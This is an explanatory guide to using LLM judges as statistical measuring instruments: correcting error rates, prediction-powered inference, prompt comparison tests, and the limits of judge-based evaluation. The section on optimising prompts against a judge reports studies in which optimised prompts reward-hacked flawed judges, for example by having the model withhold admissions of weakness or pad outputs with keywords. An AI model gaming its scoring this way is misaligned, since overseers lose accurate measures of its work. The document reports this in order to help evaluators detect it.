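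Lee and colleagues give a formula that combines all the sources of sampling error. Written for an error rate, with N verdicts and s sound and w wrong answers in the labelled sample, it is

variance = [f(1 − f)/N + (1 − e)² × spec(1 − spec)/s + e² × sens(1 − sens)/w] / J²

The standard error is the square root of this variance, which comes to 1.39 points for the shop. About 85% of the variance comes from the specificity term. If the shop knew its judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly, the standard error would be 0.35 points. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls the loss of precision from estimating the two rates the "oracle gap".

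The shop could also ignore the judge and estimate the error rate directly from the 500 labels. The standard error would then be √(0.03 × 0.97 / 500), or 0.76 points, so in this case the corrected estimate is less precise than one based on the labels alone.

Lee and colleagues derived a condition for when corrected verdicts beat human labels, assuming unlimited verdicts. A judge with equal sensitivity and specificity would need about 97.3% on both to meet it when the error rate is 3%, and about 85.4% when the error rate is 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chatbot answers.

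Correcting the verdicts is still better than reporting them raw. In simulations by Lee and colleagues with 1,000 verdicts and 200 labels, 95% confidence intervals based on raw verdicts almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the judge's mistakes cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. On Chatbot Arena, the corrected intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

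### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023. It needs no separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. It takes the judge's average over all the items and adds the average difference between human and judge on a labelled sample:

estimate = judge's average on all items + average of (human − judge) on the labelled sample

Suppose the shop draws another 500 answers at random from the same traffic, and both an employee and the judge grade them. The employee finds 17 wrong (3.4%). The judge flags 40 (8.0%), of which 14 are wrong and 26 are sound. The employee's rate is 4.6 points lower than the judge's, so the estimate is 7.25 − 4.6 = 2.65%.

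The method is unbiased however poor the judge is, because any average error in its verdicts appears in both parts and cancels out. A poor judge can still add a lot of noise. For each labelled answer, the difference is 1 if the judge misses an error, −1 if it raises a false alarm and 0 if it agrees with the employee. In the shop's traffic, 0.6% of answers are misses and 4.85% are false alarms. The average difference is therefore −0.0425, and its variance is

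0.006 + 0.0485 − 0.0425² = 0.0527

Dividing this by the 500 labels and adding the much smaller sampling error of the 10,000 verdicts gives

0.0527/500 + 0.0672/10,000 = 0.000112

The square root is 1.06 points, which is still worse than the 0.76 points from labels alone. The occasional false alarms in the labelled sample add more noise than the verdicts remove.

The remedy is to give the judge less weight. The estimate can be rewritten as

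estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on all items − judge's average on the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the plain method, and with λ = 0 it uses only the labels. The best value depends on how closely the human and judge verdicts vary together, which is their covariance. Both call an answer wrong in 2.4% of cases, so the covariance is 0.024 − 0.03 × 0.0725 = 0.0218. With n labels and N other verdicts, the best weight is

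λ = covariance / [(1 + n/N) × variance of the judge's verdicts] = 0.0218 / (1.05 × 0.0672) ≈ 0.31

In the sample above, the judge flagged 8.0% of the answers instead of the usual 7.25%. That suggests the sample happened to contain slightly more wrong answers than usual, so the method lowers the employee's figure: 3.4 + 0.31 × (7.25 − 8.0) = 3.2%.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the variance with the best weight:

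variance = (variance of human labels)/n − covariance² / [(n + n²/N) × variance of the judge's verdicts]

For the shop, the variance is 0.0000582 − 0.0000135 = 0.0000447, so the standard error is 0.67 percentage points. Without a judge, the shop would need about 650 random human labels (0.03 × 0.97 / 0.0000447) to reach that precision. The 10,000 verdicts therefore improve precision as much as about 150 extra human labels would.

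| Method, with 500 random labels | Standard error (points) | Labels alone needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| Correction formula | 1.39 | 151 |
| Prediction-powered inference, plain | 1.06 | 260 |
| Labels alone | 0.76 | 500 |
| Prediction-powered inference, weight tuned | 0.67 | 651 |

The correction formula comes last in other cases too. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, with large samples, prediction-powered inference always has a lower variance than the correction formula. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) explains that when the judge is very poor and J approaches 0, the tuned weight also approaches 0, so prediction-powered inference falls back on the human labels. The correction formula instead divides by a number close to 0 and becomes extremely unstable.

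Prediction-powered inference can also estimate scores other than an error rate. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) extended it to product search, where the measure was the share of the top four results that are relevant. People and judges label individual results, but the measure applies to a whole search. The method therefore turns the judge's relevance probabilities for the four results into one expected score per search before making the correction.

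With 30 human-labelled searches, adding Claude 3 Sonnet's verdicts on 60,000 others reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, roughly the same as having 48 labelled searches. The verdicts cost $946, but most of that was unnecessary because 3,000 searches gave almost the same standard error. Divekar has tested the extension only on search results, so it is still unproven on other data, such as the separate claims in a support answer.

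### Why more verdicts stop helping

Even with unlimited verdicts, the shop's 500 labels would be worth only about 661 labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can make n labels worth more than n / (1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the human labels and the judge's verdicts. They also prove that prediction-powered inference with the best weight is as good as any unbiased method. The shop's r² is 0.243, and 500 / (1 − 0.243) ≈ 661.

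They then prove that r² is at most 0.5 if the judge is right no more often than the model it grades. In that case, using the judge can at most halve the number of true labels needed. This limit applies to the shop, because its judge agrees with the true labels on 94.6% of answers and the assistant is right on 97%.

A simple case shows where the factor of two comes from. A judge that caught all 300 wrong answers but also flagged 300 sound ones would make as many mistakes as the assistant. Its r² would be 0.48, so its verdicts could make 500 labels worth at most 970.

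High agreement doesn't guarantee that a judge reduces the number of labels needed. A judge that flagged 3% of answers at random would agree with the true labels 94.2% of the time, almost as often as the shop's real judge. Its flag rate would even match the true error rate, but the shop would need as many labels to confirm that as it would to estimate the error rate without a judge.

The proof assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, that the team draws its labelled sample uniformly at random, and that the method has to work without prior knowledge of the judge's errors. The factor of two also depends on the judge being no more accurate than the model it grades. That assumption fails when checking an answer is much easier than writing it, when a team has enough data to train a specialised judge, or when a strong model grades a weak one.

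Raising specificity alone from 0.95 to 0.99 would make the shop's judge right 98.4% of the time, more often than the assistant. The same 10,000 verdicts would then be worth about 570 extra labels instead of 150.

Dorner and colleagues also measured how much labeling a judge could save, using models from 2024. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, the value of the labels more than doubled only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and the gain was often far smaller. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's verdicts came close to doubling the labels' value in some cases. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts helped a little on MMLU, but the value still less than doubled when Llama 3.1 405B graded the stronger Claude 3.5. Today's judges are better, but so are the models they grade, and the proof depends only on how the two compare.

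The number of human labels also limits how precisely models can be ranked. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) finds that, in most cases, the uncertainty in a new model's score shrinks only with more human comparisons, no matter how many verdicts the judges provide.

### Showing that the error rate is below a limit

Before releasing a new assistant, the shop may only want to show that the assistant's error rate is below 5%, without finding the exact rate. Feng and colleagues designed a test for this that keeps the chance of wrongly approving a model at about 5%, or another level the team chooses.

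The test first converts the limit into a flagged share. If exactly 5% of answers were wrong, the shop's judge would flag 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 8.75% of them. The test then subtracts a margin for uncertainty, including uncertainty about the judge's sensitivity and specificity. With 15 wrong and 485 correct answers in the labelled sample, the margin is 1.8 points, so the assistant passes only if the judge flags less than 6.9% of its answers. The judge flagged 7.25%, so the assistant fails.

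The same labels would be enough to approve the model without the judge. With 500 labels, the measured error rate has to be below 3.4%, and 15 wrong answers out of 500 is 3.0%. Feng and colleagues give a condition for when their test is more likely than the labels alone to approve a model that should pass, and the shop's judge is far from meeting that condition.

In Feng and colleagues' experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe chatbot answers, the test did considerably better than labels alone when the judge was good, but prediction-powered inference usually did better still. They accept this loss of power because their method shows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which helps a team decide whether to replace the judge. They also warn that the test's approximations may be poor when failures are rare, and suggest using exact binomial intervals then.

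### Choosing a judge by balanced accuracy

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend comparing candidate judges by the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.875 for the shop's judge. This average ranks judges in the same order as J because it equals (J + 1) / 2.

They argue that J determines how much of a real difference the judge preserves. If the true error rate rises from 3% to 5%, the shop's flagged share rises from 7.25% to 8.75%, so a difference of 2 points shrinks to 1.5, or 0.75 times its size. Unlike raw agreement, precision or F1, balanced accuracy also doesn't depend on how many wrong answers the labelled set contains.

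In one example from Collot and colleagues, 8.3% of the labelled outputs break a safety policy. One judge catches 76% of the violations and passes 85% of the acceptable outputs, while another catches 57% and passes 92%. The second judge has higher raw agreement (0.90 versus 0.85), but the first has higher balanced accuracy (0.81 versus 0.75). They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy selected the judge that ranked models best in 75% of the simulations, compared with 68% for raw agreement and 62% for F1.

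Choosing a judge by balanced accuracy can still lead to the wrong one for measuring a rare error. If the shop switched to a judge with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.99, balanced accuracy would fall from 0.875 to 0.845. But r² would rise from 0.243 to 0.466, so 500 labels could be worth up to 936 instead of 661. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that statistical corrections need a high correlation between judge and human labels. When errors are rare, the shop should compare candidate judges by r² at its own error rate.

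### How to draw the labelled sample

The labelled answers must come from the traffic whose error rate the team wants to know, and the team should pick them at random. Customer complaints contain too many errors to stand in for that traffic, and test questions written by the team are also unsuitable. If employees label only flagged answers, the shop will learn its judge's precision but nothing about the errors the judge missed.

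The employees should grade without seeing the judge's verdicts or critiques, because a persuasive critique could sway their labels. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues propose this rule in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) for experts checking the judges of an AI coach for dental hygiene students, though they have not yet carried out that stage. Feng and colleagues add that a team should choose its judge using a separate set of labels. Otherwise the team will tend to pick a judge that happened to do well on those answers, and the estimated error rate will look more certain than it is.

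All of these methods also treat the human labels as correct. When errors are rare, even careful employees can distort the result. If they wrongly mark 1% of sound answers as faulty, a true error rate of 3% will look like about 4%. It's worth having a second employee check every answer the first one marks as faulty.

The shop can get much more from its 500 labels by using the verdicts to decide where to spend them. It could draw 150 answers at random from the 725 flagged ones and 350 from the 9,275 that passed, then weight each group by its share of the traffic:

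error rate = 0.0725 × (share wrong among labelled flagged answers) + 0.9275 × (share wrong among labelled passed answers)

Weighting by the true shares gives an error rate of 0.0725 × 0.331 + 0.9275 × 0.0065 = 0.03, or 3%. Without the weights, counting the wrong answers in the combined sample would give about 10%.

The standard error falls to about 0.49 points, which would take roughly 1,200 labels to match with uniform random sampling. This is more than double the 500 labels used, but the limit that Dorner and colleagues proved applies only to uniform sampling. The estimate depends heavily on how many errors are found among the 350 passed answers. Only two or three are expected, so the shop should calculate its confidence interval with a method suited to small counts.

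### When the outputs change

Labels are expensive, so a team will want to reuse them after changing the prompt under test. Whether it can do so depends on what else has changed.

Suppose the assistant's error rate doubles to 6% but the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The flagged share rises from 7.25% to 9.5%. If the shop reuses its old labels, the three methods give these results on average:

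| Method | Estimate when the true rate is 6% |
|---|---|
| Correction formula | 6.0% |
| Prediction-powered inference, plain | 5.3% |
| Prediction-powered inference, weight tuned | 3.7% |

The tuned method was the most precise before the change, but now it misses most of the rise because it starts from the human-labelled error rate in the old sample and gives the new verdicts a weight of only 0.31. Lee and colleagues prefer the correction formula because, in their simulations, it was the only one of five methods that remained unbiased when the labelled sample and the new outputs had different error rates.

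That advantage disappears if the judge's own error rates change. Suppose the new prompt makes the assistant chattier, and the judge starts to flag 7% of sound answers instead of 5%. The true error rate is still 3%, but the flagged share rises to 9.2% and the correction formula gives 5.6%.

Fiedler measured how well Mistral Large judged two models' answers to the same biology questions. J was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B, so labels collected for one model would have been badly misleading for the other. The same problem can distort a comparison between two prompts.

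A judge's sensitivity can also change when the mix of errors changes. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked judges to choose between a good answer and one with a planted flaw. On a set of harder pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 89.7% of the time overall but 59.2% of the time when the flaw was an omission. If a new prompt led the shop's assistant to leave out conditions more often, the judge could miss a larger share of errors even if the judge and its prompt stayed the same. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a method that can allow for different judge error rates in different kinds of output.

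The safest course is to label a fresh random sample after any substantial change to the assistant. If the shop replaces only the judge, it can keep its human labels, as Fiedler points out, but it has to run the new judge on the same labelled answers and recalculate everything that depends on the verdicts.

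## Comparing and repairing prompts with a judge

People use "an error in a prompt" to mean three different things. The first is a defect in the text. For example, a line near the top of the shop's prompt might give customers 30 days to return an item, while a later line, left over from a Christmas promotion, gives them 60. The second is a fault that a team infers from bad answers, such as repeated promises of 60 days. The third is a regression, where someone edits the prompt and the assistant starts to get questions wrong that it used to get right.

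Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems*, sorted defects into six groups, using research papers and companies' prompting guides. Their list includes conflicting instructions, missing details, wrong facts and instructions that drop out of a long conversation. A judge can check a prompt against this list and quote any instructions that conflict. But it can't tell from the text whether a conflict matters, because the model may follow the same instruction every time.

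Verdicts on the assistant's answers can show that many answers are wrong, but not that the prompt is the cause. To find a regression, the team needs verdicts on answers from both the old and the new prompt. Even then, a single new failure is weak evidence that the new prompt is worse. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) points out that outputs vary by chance, and that a version that is better overall can still fail a case the old one passed. The team can measure the chance variation by running the old prompt twice and counting how many verdicts change.

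### Finding the cause of a bad answer

Suppose the judge flags 20 answers that promise 60 days. The team can check four possible causes in this order:

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Compare the answer with the current policy | The answer is right |
| Retrieved source | Read the policy text that the assistant received | The text is missing or out of date |
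| Prompt | Change only the suspect line and rerun the questions several times | The wrong answers stop |
| Model | Try several clear wordings, then another model | Only the other model gets it right |

The last check isn't conclusive, because a stronger model may guess what a badly written prompt was supposed to mean.

Skipping the first check can lead a team to damage a good prompt. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a case from a system that reviews contracts. A faulty data import had labelled an agreement as compliant even though it lacked required tax clauses. The AI reviewer correctly flagged the missing clauses, but the judge relied on the label and marked the reviewer wrong. An automatic optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the reviewer's prompt.

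### From test questions to an edit

The shop first needs a set of test questions that includes ordinary ones from its logs, difficult ones (such as a question about a return 31 days after delivery), and ones the assistant has got wrong before. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping such a set fixed and rerunning it whenever the model, the prompt, the retrieval method or the documents change.

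Chrome for Developers' *Run evaluations* suggests running about 30 core cases for every code change and about 1,000 before a major release. It also recommends giving the judge a note for each case on what the right answer must do. For the 31-day return, the note would be that the assistant must tell the customer the return window has closed.

The guide expects all 30 core cases to pass. With a specificity of 0.95, the shop's judge would pass all 30 sound answers only 21% of the time (0.95³⁰), assuming its false alarms are independent. Even at 0.99, it would do so only 74% of the time. Notes for each case should reduce false alarms, but someone still has to read the failures before rejecting an edit.

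The team then runs both prompts on the same questions, with the same model, settings and policy text, and has one judge grade all the answers with one rubric. The team reads the cases where the verdicts differ and groups the critiques by cause. If twelve critiques mention the 60-day promotion and three mention sale items, the team checks the promotion line first.

Atla's later product automated this grouping. According to the company's launch post on Y Combinator, one customer now spots prompt failures in days instead of weeks, but the post gives no data to support this.

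After each edit, the team should rerun all the questions, because removing the promotion line could break an answer that used to be right. After many rounds, the prompt may work better on the test questions than for real customers, so Chrome for Developers recommends a "final exam" for each release, with 1,000 inputs drawn at random from a large unseen pool.

A small set of unseen cases can't confirm much. In Wahi's largest test, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 cases used for editing and by 10.5 points on 19 unseen ones. The gain on the unseen set amounts to only two cases, though Wahi considers the result good evidence that the improvement carries over to new cases.

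### Testing whether the new prompt is better

Suppose the shop runs both prompts on 400 questions, many of them deliberately difficult, and gets these verdicts:

| | New prompt passes | New prompt fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt passes | 340 | 18 |
| Old prompt fails | 30 | 12 |

The new prompt fixes 30 cases and breaks 18. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives the change in the pass rate as

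(fixes − breaks) / N = (30 − 18) / 400 = 3 percentage points

McNemar's test checks whether chance could easily produce such a difference. It ignores the 352 questions on which both prompts got the same verdict. If the prompts were equally good, each of the other 48 would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 18:

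p = 2 × P(at least 30 heads in 48 tosses) ≈ 0.11

Two equally good prompts would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in nine, so the gain is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The new prompt may still be better, since the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −0.4 to +6.4 points. With 800 questions and the same proportions, p would be about 0.02. The team should choose the number of questions in advance, because adding more until p falls below 0.05 makes a false positive more likely.

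Before a release, a team may only want to know whether the new version is worse. For this, *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses a one-sided version of the test, which checks for evidence that breaks make up more than half of the changes. Here they make up 37.5%, so there is no evidence of an overall decline.

An overall gain can hide a loss on one type of question, so Muse and colleagues argue for testing groups of related cases. Suppose 40 of the 400 questions are about sale items, and the new prompt fixes one of these and breaks eleven. The p-value for this group is about 0.006. If the team tests five groups, it can divide the 0.05 threshold by five to allow for the extra chances of a false result, and the decline on sale items is still significant at the resulting threshold of 0.01.

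These calculations treat the judge's verdicts as correct, but most of the 48 changes could be the judge's mistakes. Suppose both prompts give sound answers to 370 of the questions. If the judge has a specificity of 0.95 and its false alarms are independent, it would report about 18 fixes and 18 breaks among those questions (370 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 18). An employee should read all 48 pairs of answers and a random sample of the rest, where the judge may have missed errors.

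### How a judge can invent an improvement

McNemar's test can't show whether a judge's error rates differ between the two prompts. Suppose the new prompt asks for a warmer tone, and the answers become longer and better formatted. The assistant is still wrong 3% of the time, but the judge is more lenient because it favors length and style. Its sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.60, and its specificity rises from 0.95 to 0.98.

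| Per 10,000 answers | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 240 | 180 |
| Wrong answers missed | 60 | 120 |
| Sound answers flagged | 485 | 194 |
| Flagged share | 7.25% | 3.74% |
| True error rate | 3% | 3% |

The flagged share falls by almost half, while the judge misses twice as many wrong answers. Testing more questions would only make the false improvement look more certain. With the old sensitivity and specificity, the correction formula gives an impossible error rate of −1.7%, from which the team could at least tell that the judge's behaviour has changed.

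*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) shows that the distortion in a judge's comparison of two prompts equals the difference between its net errors on them. Net error is the share of outputs the judge flags minus the true error rate. It is 4.25 percentage points for the old prompt and 0.74 for the new one, and the difference of 3.51 points accounts for the entire apparent improvement.

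A comparison can also come out backwards if the judge makes more errors on one version than on the other. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, gives an example in which a new version raises the share of good answers from 63% to 65%. The judge rejects 95% of bad answers from both versions, but it accepts 90% of good answers from the old version and only 87% from the new one, so the measured share of good answers falls by 0.25 percentage points.

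Crayton checked whether an automatic scorer's error rate differed between prompts. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, and follow-up prompts put different kinds of pressure on them. The scorer marked unsupported claims and sent unclear cases to an LLM judge. Its F1 score over all the prompts was 0.916, but its false-alarm rate varied from 2.6% to 33.3% from one prompt to another. With only 48 answers per prompt, that range could be due to chance.

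A comparison on 300 matched cases gives stronger evidence. According to the scorer, a follow-up that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points over a neutral follow-up. The increase was only 2.3 points according to a separate reference grader, with a confidence interval that included zero. The scorer's estimate was 7.0 points higher (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8). In two other comparisons, the scorer and the reference grader agreed on the direction of the effect. The reference grader was also an LLM, so the study can't establish which was right.

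Crayton recommends labelling both prompts' answers to the same questions. Correcting each prompt's rate with a separate sample of 48 labels didn't work well. The correction changed one apparent difference between prompts from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

The shop would have even more trouble measuring sensitivity this way, because 48 random answers would contain only one or two errors. It could instead plant the same mistakes in 100 correct answers from each prompt. If the judge caught about 80 of the mistakes in one prompt's answers and about 60 in the other's, the difference would be hard to explain by chance. Planted mistakes may be easier to spot than natural ones, so this check is better for comparing the prompts than for estimating the judge's sensitivity.

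### Criteria that change during grading

A team's idea of a good answer can also change while it compares prompts. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this *criteria drift*. They built EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, writes several possible checks for each, and selects those that best match a person's grades. Nine practitioners used it to check the names that a language model had extracted from tweets.

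Some participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output. Others reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them first rejected any output containing a term that wasn't a proper noun, then accepted outputs if most of the terms were proper nouns. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one participant said. When asked whether the final checks matched their grades, participants gave ratings from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale.

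The study was small and did not measure how much drift affects a comparison of prompts. But Shankar and colleagues doubt that people would settle on fixed criteria if they had more time, because new outputs keep raising questions. They suggest that people may need to regrade outputs or rethink their criteria whenever the outputs change.

In the shop's case, an employee reading the warmer answers might decide that the phrase "we'll sort this out for you" promises too much. If the employee marks down only the new answers for this, the new prompt will look worse, even if the old answers made similar promises. Whenever the team changes the rubric, it should regrade both sets of answers and redo the human labels.

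A comparison of prompts should also check that the judge responds to changes in its criteria. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the criteria for 1,000 health conversations, so every verdict should have reversed too. Only 16.8% of verdicts reversed for answers from Gemma and 32.2% for answers from Llama. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some of them may have been faulty.

Later guidance recommends that people agree on the criteria first. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* sets a target kappa of at least 0.61 between experts. *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, from the same site, recommends 30 to 50 labelled examples, a target such as 85% agreement, and a final check on 20 unseen examples. Agreement on 17 of those 20 would meet the target, but the true rate could be from about 64% to 95%.

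The final check matters because a team can fit the judge's prompt too closely to its examples. Wahi tuned a code-quality judge to 80% agreement on 15 directories, but agreement was only 51.9% on the full set of 54. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) proposes checks that a rubric revision must pass before it replaces the old version, and tests them on 20 series of revisions, eight of them with human labels.

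### Optimising a prompt against a judge

Some teams automate prompt editing. In GEPA, a widely used method, a program runs a prompt on a few tasks and gives the answers and scores to a language model, which rewrites the prompt. The program keeps the new version as a candidate if the score improves. When the scores come from a judge, the rewrites can raise them by exploiting the judge's mistakes as well as by improving the answers.

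*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) tested GEPA on three tasks with deliberately flawed scoring. In one, a model had to link two words through common phrases and then criticise its own answer. The judge also saw the criticism, so the model could score higher by not admitting weaknesses. Across the tasks, optimisation generally raised the flawed score and lowered a separate measure of true quality.

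The optimised prompts often described the trick in plain words. When another model deleted those lines, true quality rose again. A team can therefore catch some of these tricks by reading the optimised prompt before using it. In most runs, Biddulph and Carroll told the optimiser to look for such tricks, so the study doesn't show how often they arise in normal use.

Wahi found a similar problem in contract review. A judge compared the reviewer's explanations with reference explanations and favoured those that contained certain keywords. The optimiser added standard text full of those keywords, and the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the reviewer was no better at finding faults in contracts.

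The amount of gaming may depend on the optimiser. In *PrefPO* (2026), an LLM judge flagged 86% of prompts from an optimiser called TextGrad as gaming the criteria, compared with 37% of those from PrefPO. It also flagged 12.8% of the prompts before optimisation, which suggests some flags reflect unclear cases.

Testing on unseen questions won't catch this kind of gaming if the same judge grades the answers, because text that raises the judge's scores on the practice questions will usually raise them on new ones too. People therefore need to label some of the answers to the unseen questions.

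Wahi also has one model diagnose failures and another write the edit, and neither can apply it. Fixed checks in code can reject an edit even if an LLM reviewer approves it. Over about 50 rounds, these safeguards blocked or reversed changes 13 times, including one that had cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Wahi did not run a comparison without the safeguards.

### Results from production

The largest measured gain comes from Nubank, a financial company. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes how the company's team revised prompts with human input and used GEPA to make its judge more consistent. In an A/B test, which compares versions on live customers, the new card-delivery assistant raised a customer-recommendation score by 37 points and the share of customers who needed no human help by 29 points. The new assistant differed in other ways too, so the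 gains can't be credited to the judge or the prompt edits alone.

Nubank also reports a strong correlation between its results in simulated conversations and those with real customers. In the simulation, described in *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), one model plays a customer with a given name, city, problem and tone, while another generates mock results for the assistant's tool calls.

Better scores from a judge don't always lead to better results with users. Schultzberg tested this on 183 headline comparisons from the news site Upworthy, using GPT-4o-mini to rate how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. Changes in these ratings explained only about 2% of the variation in how the headlines affected clicks, even after a correction for measurement noise. The judge rated clarity, which may not be what makes people click.

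The shop could see a similar mismatch between policy accuracy and customer satisfaction. A customer who correctly learns that the 30 days have passed may be less satisfied than one who is wrongly told there are 30 more days. If the shop starts approving prompts on the judge's scores alone, it will stop learning whether those scores still predict results with customers. Schultzberg therefore recommends still A/B testing a random share of the changes the shop would have approved.

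## When a judge is a suitable measuring instrument

A team that lets a judge stand in for human graders relies on five premises:

1. The team can state the criterion.
2. The judge can tell whether an output meets it.
3. The judge's errors don't favour one of the systems being compared.
4. Nobody is optimising a system against the judge.
5. People keep checking the verdicts as the outputs change.

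If one of them fails, the judge may still be good enough for a less demanding task. A judge that favours one assistant can't settle which of two assistants is better, but it can still flag suspicious answers for an employee to read.

### Stating the criterion

Code can check a criterion as definite as an 80-word limit, so a judge adds nothing. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to consider how complex the outputs are when weighing judges against rule-based graders.

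Medicine provides good evidence that people can also write down less definite criteria. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) tests chatbots on 5,000 health conversations. The 262 doctors who worked on it wrote separate criteria for each conversation, such as whether the reply tells the user to call an ambulance, instead of trying to define a good answer in general. They also gave each criterion points. GPT-4.1 then decides whether a reply meets each one.

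Writing a criterion down can also change it. The Network warns that automation can push evaluators to measure what a machine can score easily instead of what they wanted to know. The shop might want replies that calm an upset customer, find this hard to describe, and end up grading whether the reply contains an apology.

The problem is worst for open preference, where graders say which answer they like better. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had annotators compare chatbot replies in seven languages. Asked which reply sounded more human, the annotators called 2.5% of the Hindi pairs and 95.1% of the French pairs a tie. The replies differed between languages, but the annotators had probably also interpreted the criterion differently. A judge that applied one interpretation to every language would disagree with at least some of them.

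### Recognising whether an output meets it

Judges do best when the text they are given contains the evidence for the verdict. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verdicts a judge can read off the text from verdicts it has to work out. The paper compares GPT-6 Astra with JEV, a judge that returns only a probability for each label and costs 277 times less. JEV came within about three percentage points of GPT-6 on ordinary preferences and on checking answers against supplied evidence or final answers against a reference. It was 7 to 28 points behind on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles.

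The shop's returns rule can produce either kind of verdict. The judge can see that "You have 60 days" conflicts with the policy by reading the two together. But suppose a customer received a parcel on 28 February and asks on 31 March whether they can still return it. The judge has to count the days to see that the window closed on 30 March. If a program works out the deadline and adds it to the judge's prompt, the judge only has to compare two dates.

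A reference answer lets a judge assess responses to a question it can't answer, provided the reference is correct. When judges have neither a reference nor a source, their confidence can be misleading. In Li and colleagues' test on prose without a reference, every LLM judge performed close to chance but was still confident.

A judge doesn't always need to be able to do the work it grades. In OpenAI's *PaperBench* (2025), AI agents try to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. o3-mini earned less than 3% of the marks as an agent, partly because it tended to stop early. As a judge, it reached an F1 of 0.83 against human experts' verdicts on partial replications of five papers.

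The rubrics make this possible by dividing the 20 papers into 8,316 separate requirements, which OpenAI developed with the papers' authors. The judge decides only whether the submitted files meet one requirement at a time, and never has to decide whether a replication is good as a whole. Grading one submission this way cost about $66, while an expert would need tens of hours. Five papers are weak evidence that the judge is reliable on the others, though, and with an F1 of 0.83 it still gets many single requirements wrong.

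A model that does a task well isn't necessarily a good judge of it either. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, AICET's summary of a study by Jain and colleagues from a centre at the National University of Singapore, reports that models with high Elo ratings, which are based on head-to-head comparisons, weren't reliably good at rejecting invalid feedback.

A judge may also recognise one kind of error and miss another. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* found that the judges best at noticing false facts tended to be the worst at noticing omissions. The rank correlation was −0.86, though this is a rough figure because only seven judges were tested. On a set of difficult pairs involving answers that claim too much, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 90.8% accurate and Gemini 2.5 Flash 72.4%. The shop should therefore choose its judge by the errors its assistant makes. If the assistant tends to leave out conditions, a high overall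 score is weak evidence that the judge will notice. This includes the scores of 95% or more that Norman and colleagues measured for the best judges on JudgeBench.

### Specialist fields

RAND, an American research organisation, warns that judges can disagree with experts, particularly in specialised scientific and safety-critical fields. OpenAI checked this for HealthBench by comparing GPT-4.1's verdicts with doctors' on 34 criteria that apply to many of the conversations. GPT-4.1's macro-F1, which averages the F1 for "met" and "not met", was 0.71. Doctors also disagreed with one another, and GPT-4.1 did better than the average doctor in five of seven subject areas. The check didn't cover the tens of thousands of criteria that doctors wrote for single conversations.

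de Oliveira and colleagues avoided the need for new ratings from doctors by deriving the correct verdicts from existing medical benchmarks. Their trained 8-billion-parameter judge matched or beat leading general models at checking extracts from clinical trials and answers to questions about research abstracts. The general models were clearly better on multiple-choice exam questions. This fits the pattern in the JEV study, because a judge can find the first kind of answer in the text but needs medical knowledge for the second.

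The small judge improved when it first learned from a stronger model's verdicts and was then rewarded for correct verdicts of its own. Training with rewards alone left it 6 percentage points worse than before training. The correct verdicts all came from benchmark answers, so the study can't show whether doctors would agree with the judge on a real patient's question.

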